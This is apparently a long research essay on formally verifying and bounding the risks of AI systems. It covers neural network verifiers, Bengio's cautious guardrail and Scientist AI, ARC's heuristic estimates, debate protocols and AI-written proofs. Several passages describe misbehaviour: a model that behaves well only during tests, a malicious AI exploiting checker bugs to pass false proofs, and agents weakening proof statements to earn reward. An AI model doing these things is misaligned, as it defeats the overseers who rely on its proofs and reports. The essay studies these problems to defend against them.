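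The 2026 competition included a stability problem for a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe the drone's state, and the network to verify had only 275 weights. Entrants had to determine whether the stability conditions held throughout each of 80 bands of values of *V*. α,β-CROWN proved that they did in 68 bands and found violations in the other 12. A second set of problems had 12 safety certificates for systems with two to six dimensions. Six of the certificates proved valid and six did not.

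In the drone problem, another small network approximates the drone's physics. The proof therefore applies to that approximation, and extending it to a real drone would require a bound on the difference between them. The number of dimensions is a harder limit. Trying 100 values for each of six numbers gives 10¹² combinations, and 20 numbers would give 10⁴⁰. Verifiers use much more efficient methods, but their work can still grow steeply with each added dimension, and a national power grid has thousands.

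Certificates can do better when the system has more structure. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) used tiny networks to help prove that computer chip designs meet their specifications. The method handled larger designs than traditional symbolic model checking could, but checking the networks took most of the computing time.

### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

General-purpose verifiers don't use any knowledge of how a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge could make a proof shorter. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They aimed to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all possible lists of four numbers, not just those near one example.

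There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. Trying them all gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. That is feasible here, but would not be for longer lists.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest usually dominates, and the network copies whatever gets the most attention. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that gets certain simple lists right must also get their mixtures right, so the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still shows an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

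Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee. A version with about two million operations guarantees 70.2%, and some others guarantee less than 30%. The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume that the parts of the network nobody can explain do as much damage as possible. Suppose 1,000 unexplained terms each shift the score of an answer by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically below 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the network would almost never make a mistake, but the proof would fail.

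Gross and colleagues recovered part of the loss in a case where two terms depend on the same number. Bounding the terms separately lets that number take two values at once, as *x*₂ did in the two-neuron example. Moving the shared part into one of the terms before bounding them raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. This works only where someone knows what the terms share. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network cancel.

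That would be a problem for larger models, which have many more layers for errors to pass through. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the proof method as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound.

### Designing networks that are easier to verify

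Engineers can also choose or train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. One approach penalises loose bounds during training, so the network learns to classify pictures correctly in a way that a verifier can confirm. The competition's hardest picture problems came from such networks. The better of two networks trained on small colour pictures classified 83.5% of them correctly, and for 66.0% of the pictures a verifier could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these pictures correctly. When the permitted change rose from 2 to 8, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proven share to 35.5%.

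Only part of the gap between the network's 83.5% accuracy and its 66.0% proven share comes from a lack of computing time. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 6.6% of the pictures. For at least another 10.9%, it found a change that fools the network, so no amount of computing power would produce a proof. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but had a lower proven share and more than twice as many timeouts.

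A network's design can matter even more than its training. For example, a network might read text one word at a time and rotate a pair of internal numbers by 45 degrees at each step. Rotation doesn't make the pair any larger, but interval bounds widen by a factor of about 1.4 every time, because they are calculated without using the relationship between the two numbers. After 20 steps, the bounds are 1,024 times too wide. If the network instead multiplies each number by 0.9, the bounds shrink along with the numbers.

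This difference shows up in trained models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured the largest change to a single word that interval bounds could prove harmless. In two older designs, GRU and LSTM, the provable change was typically at least a thousand times smaller for a word 128 places back than for an adjacent word. In Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer that keeps its internal numbers mostly separate, the provable change did not collapse even over 1,024 places. Mamba was designed for speed, so verifiability need not always reduce performance. Still, a bound that remains useful over a long text is only one part of a safety proof.

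The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that any network can be closely imitated by one for which interval bounds work well, but the imitating network is probably exponentially large.

### Can this reach frontier models?

Sceptics' common objection that verification doesn't scale covers several problems that need different solutions. The most obvious is a shortage of computing power, which a rich consortium could reduce. Standard tools, for instance, have to fit all their calculations into the memory of one chip. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from AI training to spread the work over several chips. This allows larger networks to be verified, but in the worst case the computing power needed still grows exponentially, doubling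 with each unit added to the network.

Loose bounds are a more fundamental problem, because a bigger computer will only calculate the same useless range faster. Splitting can tighten the range, but it takes more computation. The better remedies are new mathematics, training that penalises loose bounds, and designs in which errors don't build up. All of them require changes to the model or a deep understanding of it. A laboratory that trained its own models could try these remedies, but a safety centre that received finished models from companies would struggle to use them.

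Even with perfect bounds and unlimited computing power, someone would still need a property worth proving. Nobody has a formal definition of honest advice, and some properties that people can write down are false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time, so a verifier could only confirm that the model isn't stable under such replacements. A different prediction may also be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

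The sceptics are therefore right that nobody can prove today's frontier models safe in general, and more computing power alone won't change that. Their argument is much weaker against the wider project, because the frontier model doesn't have to be the system that acts. It could design a small network for one job, train it and find a certificate for it. A verifier could then check the small network, so nobody would have to trust the model that designed it.

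Parts of this already work. The drone controller and its certificate were tiny. AI can also help build the tools. Two researchers created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling only 56 fewer questions than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

But a small network can replace a large one only if the task is simple. A few thousand weights may be enough to keep a drone level, but they can't store the knowledge needed to answer medical questions. Tasks such as driving fall between these extremes, since the controller might be simple but the camera system isn't. The frontier model would also remain unverified, so the scheme is safe only if the small network has sole control of the equipment.

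## Bounding risk where full proof is out of reach

Tasks that draw on broad knowledge, such as answering medical questions, need models far too large to verify. Some researchers therefore look for a weaker result, such as a bound that holds only under certain assumptions, or an estimate calculated from the model's weights instead of from a test record. An estimate with no limit on its error isn't what Dalrymple and colleagues call a strong guarantee, but it can cover failures too rare to show up in testing.

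### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

The gatekeepers described so far check an action against one world model. Yoshua Bengio proposes keeping many models, weighting each by the evidence, and blocking an action if any plausible model predicts too high a risk of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the models to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority could outvote that member, but if the committee acts on the highest risk any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

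Some theories deserve less attention than others, so each one starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI plans to fast-charge a large battery, and the operator accepts at most a 5% risk of fire.

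| Theory | Prior weight | Probability it gave to the test readings | New weight | Risk of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cells are sound | 50% | 90% | 75% | 0.1% |
| The cells have aged | 30% | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| The cells have a manufacturing fault | 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% |

With the new weights, the average risk is 2.3%. A guardrail that relies on the average would allow the charge, even though the risk is 40% if the cells are faulty.

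The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a chosen fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all heavier ones. If α is 10%, the guardrail drops the fault theory, so the highest remaining risk is 1% and the charge goes ahead. If α is 4%, it keeps all three theories and blocks the charge.

Let *P* be the prior weight of the true theory. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α/*P*, the following holds at all times and for every action:

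true risk of harm ≤ highest risk under any theory the guardrail keeps

If the cells are faulty and α is 4%, this probability is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. Raising it to 99% would require an α of 0.2%, so the guardrail would have to keep accounting for the fault theory until its weight fell to about one in 500.

The proof uses the same argument as the example of the robot near the cliff. Let *w* be the current weight of the true theory. Because that theory describes how the data arise, 1/*w* does not rise on average. It starts at 1/*P*, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/*P*. As long as 1/*w* stays at or below 1/α, *w* is at least α, and the guardrail keeps the true theory because the combined weights never exceed 100%.

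The observations don't have to be independent. If they are, a simpler rule is to use the theory with the largest product of weight and risk, which in the example is the fault theory, at 5% × 40%. But this rule is certain to work only after a large enough number of observations, and the theorem doesn't give that number.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list. If the real danger is a blocked vent and no listed theory includes vents, the 99% is meaningless. The operator might discover the gap from readings that are very unlikely under every listed theory, but not if the hazard leaves no trace before the first fire.

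Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. Ten hidden bits determined the average payouts, so there were 1,024 possible theories. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the player rarely died but won little. With a high α, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem didn't produce a clearly better guardrail even in a game small enough for a computer to weigh every theory. For a power grid, a neural network would have to approximate the weights, and the AI proposing the actions might find and exploit the network's errors.

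### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose research follows Bengio's ideas, wants to build the system that would do this weighing. Its design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. Separate code proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates the harm each might cause.

LawZero hopes to keep goals out of the Predictor in two ways. First, if a newspaper writes that a bridge is safe, the data set records only that the newspaper made this claim. "The bridge is safe" becomes a hypothesis that might explain the claim, so people can ask the Predictor whether it is true rather than what a newspaper would write. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. Otherwise, a system that forecasts bank failures could improve its score by making forecasts that start bank runs.

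*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. The paper groups all possible Predictors by how far they are from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

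They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a plot needs 30 separate underestimates of risk, and a random Predictor has an independent 50% chance of making each one. About one Predictor in a billion would make all 30. Even if training made such Predictors 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a million.

Almost all the difficulty lies in showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but measure neither. The example's assumption that the mistakes are independent is also optimistic, because one change to a network's weights could lower all 30 estimates together. Researchers could test the assumption by training thousands of small Predictors from different random starts and counting how many consistently understate one kind of harm. If this pattern were far more common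 among the trained Predictors than among untrained ones with similar errors, *C* would be large.

The theorem also covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse, malicious queries, mistakes caused by a lack of data, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It measures danger by the beliefs that the data support, and those beliefs may omit a hazard.

So far LawZero has published much more theory than engineering. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which the organization needs to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

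Even a good Predictor would need other safeguards around it, and *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls. In one case from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an AI agent handling an appeal to restore a video asked a different predictive guardrail about its plan to file a dispute. The guardrail returned a risk score of zero, and the agent concluded that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with the plan. A risk score doesn't establish that those conditions are met, so a gatekeeper would have to check them separately.

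### Estimating behaviour from the weights

In their compact proofs, Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst case for the parts of a network that nobody understood. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), led by Paul Christiano, instead treats those parts as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. This reasoning is called a heuristic argument.

Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal checks both fail, and each fails on one input in 1,000. From these rates alone, we can prove only that both fail on at most one input in 1,000. If we assume the failures are unrelated, we can estimate that both fail on one input in a million. Suppose we then find that both checks always fail on text in a certain rare script, which makes up one input in 10,000. The estimate rises to about one in 10,000. The first estimate was a hundred times too low because it assumed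 the failures were unrelated.

Heuristic arguments also differ from sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating the average score of every whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 numbers are checked, and 530 score +1 and 470 score −1. A sampler would estimate an average of 60/1,000, or 0.06. ARC's method starts by assuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated, so the surplus of 60 is no evidence about the other billion numbers, and the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. The method never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen, which is the assumption a model would exploit by behaving well only during tests.

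### Experiments on rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods of estimating how often a small transformer, given random text of a specified kind, would choose a particular next word or word fragment. The models had one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always fail to produce that word or fragment even once.

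The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected the estimate for favoring unusual inputs. They fail if the search can't find such inputs, as with a well-hidden backdoor. Another method split the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than searching but more accurate than plain sampling.

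But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the recombining method tends to overestimate rare events for this reason, while the search methods often return zero for the rarest ones. Their own method breaks a rare event into more common stages. For example, five stages that each pass one case in ten give a probability of one in 100,000. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombining method could do better because it errs on the high side, which a safety auditor might well prefer.

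ARC has since turned to simpler networks with random weights, as Jacob Hilton explained in an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design, some calculation from the weights estimates a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling does, on average over random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for wide networks with a fixed number of layers. The method starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, along with finer details of the distribution's shape, without running any inputs through the network.

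For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. For rare events, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695.

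These results are impressive, but they are for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network, which learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. Depth is another obstacle. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that ARC set up to improve the method, and *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the networks in the contest's first phase were 32 layers deep.

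### Whether every surprise has an explanation

The approach assumes that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, someone can find the reason. In the example of the two checks, the reason was the rare script. If the estimates for a trained network were consistently wrong and a thorough search found no explanation, that would count against the assumption. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of using such explanations to revise an estimate, and says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

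Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what running it would reveal. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism in this way, then in the worst case no efficient analysis of the finished network could find it. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each mechanism as it forms, which only a laboratory that trains its own models could do.

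David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises another problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A model's plan to deceive people may have no effect on its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. The method would have to pick up such plans reliably without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details, and Matolcsi sees no way to ensure this. ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, but it didn't claim they will be more comforting.

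In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is probably not practical. If the approach fails, there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. A consortium would therefore risk little by following this work, but could not base a guarantee on it today.

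### Debate between two AIs

Other guarantees depend on training having gone well enough. One example is the guarantee for a debate protocol that Geoffrey Irving worked on at the UK government's AI Security Institute, with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. Two AIs argue about a question too hard for a person to judge directly. They break it into smaller and smaller claims until a person can settle one of them, and the result determines their rewards.

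Earlier versions had a serious weakness. Suppose a large number is the product of two different primes, but Alice, one of the AIs, claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both AIs know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Bob, the other AI, has to choose a range to dispute, and will usually choose one where Alice's claim is true.

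In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob instead gives each of Alice's smaller claims a probability of being true. Alice picks a claim, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong. In the example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice can't tell which range it is in either, so she can't gain from his ignorance.

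The protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Then ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the flaws are related. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable, with a ρ of 100. If an honest Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her even when she is right, which is the safer kind of mistake.

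The theorem guarantees that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if both AIs play close enough to their best strategies. It also requires that her arguments be stable and that she know the answers to all the smaller claims, except on a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where *d* measures how many times the debate breaks claims down. If ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, accuracy is guaranteed to be above 95% only if those conditions fail on at most one question in 25,600. If *d* is 10, they can fail on at most about one question in 420 million. Bob also needs roughly eight times as much computing power for each extra claim Alice makes at once.

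The theorem assumes that training finds strategies this close to the best, and this is its most doubtful assumption. Researchers can test it on questions with known answers. If a dishonest Alice keeps earning more than the theorem allows, training hasn't produced a good enough Bob. The accuracy is also an average over a particular set of questions, so the remaining 5% could include all the dangerous ones. Debate may therefore be a good way to train an AI but a poor substitute for a gatekeeper when an attacker chooses the questions.

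An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main result. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. A proof assistant would not have accepted the faulty proof.

### Estimates in a safety case

Sceptics can fairly object that an estimate is not a guarantee. The estimate for the two internal checks was a hundred times too low, and nothing in the calculation showed the error. The usual reply is that engineers have never relied on proof alone. Before a nuclear plant or a railway signalling system goes into service, its operators often have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A safety case might combine a proof that the software never opens two valves at once with an estimate of how often a valve sticks. Aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below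 about one per billion flight hours. They can't test for that rate directly, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts.

This is a good defence of estimates about valves, because valves don't fail deliberately. The Alignment Research Center draws the same distinction when it accepts sampling as a way to learn what people ask a chatbot, but not how the chatbot behaves. Training has optimised the chatbot to look good to people and may have taught it to deceive them, whereas nothing has optimised the rest of the world that way.

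A consortium could use proofs to limit what an untrusted model can do, and estimate the risks from the sensors, switches and weather that those limits depend on. If a proof shows that an accident requires both a sensor and its backup to fail, engineers can measure how often each fails and check whether the same fault could disable both. They have no comparable way to measure how often a capable model will deceive them.

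## Using AI to write proofs and verified software

A laboratory needs software with proven properties, such as a gatekeeper or a sandbox, to limit what an untrusted model can do. Engineers have known for decades how to prove such properties, but because of the cost they did so for only a small number of programs.

### Why proofs were expensive

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls every other program's access to memory and hardware. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the seL4 team needed two person-years to design and write about 10,000 lines of code. Proving that the code does exactly what its specification requires took another 20 person-years, 11 for the proof itself and nine for research and better tools. The proof has 480,000 lines. At 11 person-years per 10,000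 lines, proving a million lines of code would take 1,100 person-years, and a desktop operating system has tens of millions of lines. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

Much of the work in such a proof goes into invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the program does, such as "no two programs can write to the same private memory". Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so adding an invariant means checking every operation again. A microkernel is especially hard because its parts depend on one another and its correct behaviour takes many pages to describe. CompCert, a verified compiler, took only three person-years. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions for a chip, and its specification is short because it only requires the translation to behave as the original does. CompCert also works in more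 than ten passes, so its author could prove each one correct separately.

The verified programs weren't much slower than ordinary ones. The seL4 kernel passes a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel.

### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the HACMS programme to find out whether proofs would stop real attackers. It began by giving professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, and the hackers broke into all of them. In one demonstration they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

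The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about it. The software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which rules out a large family of attacks. It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect, though an attacker can still block messages by jamming the radio. The hackers got the source code and another six weeks, and this time they couldn't break in.

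The second round more closely resembled the problem of containing an AI. Most vehicles include some software that nobody has verified, so the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for the verified software and one for an unverified camera application. They set up Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, in a similar way. This time the hackers started inside the camera's compartment with full administrator rights. They destroyed the camera application, once while the quadcopter was in the air, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

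In the last phase, the engineers added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. This design is close to the simplex architecture and ran on a real helicopter. Malware couldn't make the helicopter leave the permitted area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker introduced it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

Six weeks without a break-in would be modest evidence on its own, but it is stronger here because the hackers were free to look for anything the proofs had left out and found nothing within the rules. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, which the programme assumed was correct.

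### Proofs from an untrusted author

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann called proof-writing one of the best applications for language models. It doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

Suppose someone wants a function that takes two positions in a list, *low* and *high*, and returns a position between them. An AI writes (*low* + *high*)/2, along with a proof. The checker rejects the proof and reports that it fails to show that *low* + *high* fits into 32 bits. The AI can't prove this because it isn't always true. If *low* is 2 billion and *high* is 3 billion, the sum exceeds the largest 32-bit number, about 4.3 billion, and wraps around to a smaller one, so the function returns roughly 353 million. The AI changes the code to *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2, which can never exceed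 *high*, and the checker accepts the new proof.

The AI could have satisfied the checker more easily by keeping the faulty code and adding the assumption that *low* + *high* is small enough. That proof would also be valid, but the function would still fail on very long lists. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. People therefore have to set the statement in advance, and a separate program has to confirm that the finished proof proves exactly that statement.

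### What people still have to trust

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes. It includes the checker and the specification and, for software, usually the compiler and the hardware.

A proof checker needs to be more reliable when the proofs come from a malicious AI than when they come from an honest mathematician. AI can now find bugs that people have missed for years, so a malicious one might find a bug in the checker and write a false "proof" that exploits it. The best defence is a second, independently written checker, since the same exploit is unlikely to work on both. Lean also lets an author declare any statement an axiom, which it then accepts without proof, so somebody has to list the axioms that a proof uses.

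A compiler can turn correct code into a faulty program. One remedy is to verify the compiler, as with CompCert. Another is to prove properties of the compiled program directly, meaning the instructions the chip runs. The seL4 team removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel behaves as the source code does. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic published a proof covering everything an ordinary Linux program does when it runs on x86, the type of chip in most laptops and servers. Frontier models and human experts produced the proof together. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind.

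A proof about instructions assumes that the chip carries them out as its manual says. For some chips, engineers have proved part of this too. The non-profit lowRISC has an open proof for Ibex, a small processor. It shows that, given equivalent inputs, the design will always produce the same sequence of memory operations as the official specification of RISC-V, an open standard for chip instructions. The proof has caveats about how the processor fetches instructions and which configuration is covered. If a proof about a program relies on the same specification, engineers can join the two results. These proofs don't cover the physical chip, which can have manufacturing defects or suffer from attacks such as Rowhammer.

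A buyer can't tell from the word "verified" how large the trusted base is. The Ethereum Foundation examined the proofs for SP1, which produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs' creators openly made the usual assumptions, including that Lean's checker is sound. They also made three assumptions that an attacker would target first: that the mechanism joining the separately proved components works, that memory is consistent, and that certain lookup tables are right.

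### The results of 2026

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a gap that took a year to repair. In 2024 mathematicians began putting a proof into Lean, which they expected to take years. Anthropic did it in 11 days with dozens of copies of its model Claude, which wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library.

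That proof followed a known argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a previously unknown proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that its more than 175,000 modules passed their checks, which included two independent verifiers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Within a week it had been shortened to 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version too. The checker can process either version, but people who want to understand the argument need the short one.

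Anthropic and the company Theorem announced the largest result for software in October, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs use, for example to read a file format. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Claude turned such tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs. They show that on any input below 64 megabytes (the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits), each program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

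The proofs come to about 180 million lines, about 375 times as many as for seL4, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because writing a program and its proof together is much easier, but AI has made that advice less important.

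But the property is far weaker than the one for seL4. It covers only the test programs, so a library might still crash when other software uses it in a way that no test does. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most computers use other types. They also leave out programs with several threads, code that loads other code while running, and hardware faults. A library can also give wrong answers without crashing. For example, one that checks passwords could accept every password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

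Two smaller results in the same project went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To test this in practice, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the other 850 or so cases were known oddities.

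Getting from a precise statement to a proof now takes much less work, but that doesn't imply that proofs about AI in the physical world will soon be routine. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, everyone agrees what it means, and its statement was already in the library. Compression has a public standard, and "does not crash" means the same for every program. A power grid has no agreed statement of what to prove, and the facts about its cables and customers aren't in any library. None of the results above is about a trained network, either.

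### When verified software fails

Known failures of verified systems tend to occur in parts the proof doesn't cover. In 2011 researchers tested compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert, a partly verified compiler. Fisher and colleagues explain that the CompCert bugs were in a part not yet verified and in the description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the researchers found no case where CompCert's verified part produced wrong code, but they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

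Wi-Fi had a more serious failure. Researchers had proved that the encryption key a device and a router agree on under the WPA2 standard stays secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to read people's traffic without learning the key. The proof didn't cover when a device should start using the key, and an attacker could make the device start again with the same one, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat.

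AI makes this kind of mistake easier to make, since it can now write the specification as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe a model that had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another test, Claude had to describe how a particular database keeps its copies consistent, and it gave essentially the textbook version of the method. The description passed every check but had little to do with the database. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

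People make these errors too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified programs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. These were the reference specifications used to evaluate all others on the benchmark.

### Models that prove each answer

The methods so far prove something about a program once, before anyone uses it. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues have proposed self-proving models, which prove that each answer is correct as they give it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how a fixed, handwritten verifier questions the trained model about every answer.

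Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a model answers 21 and also supplies two integers, −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of that equation, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. This proves the answer is right, and the verifier needs only a few arithmetic operations. If the model had answered 7, no pair of integers would have passed the check, because the left side is always a multiple of 21.

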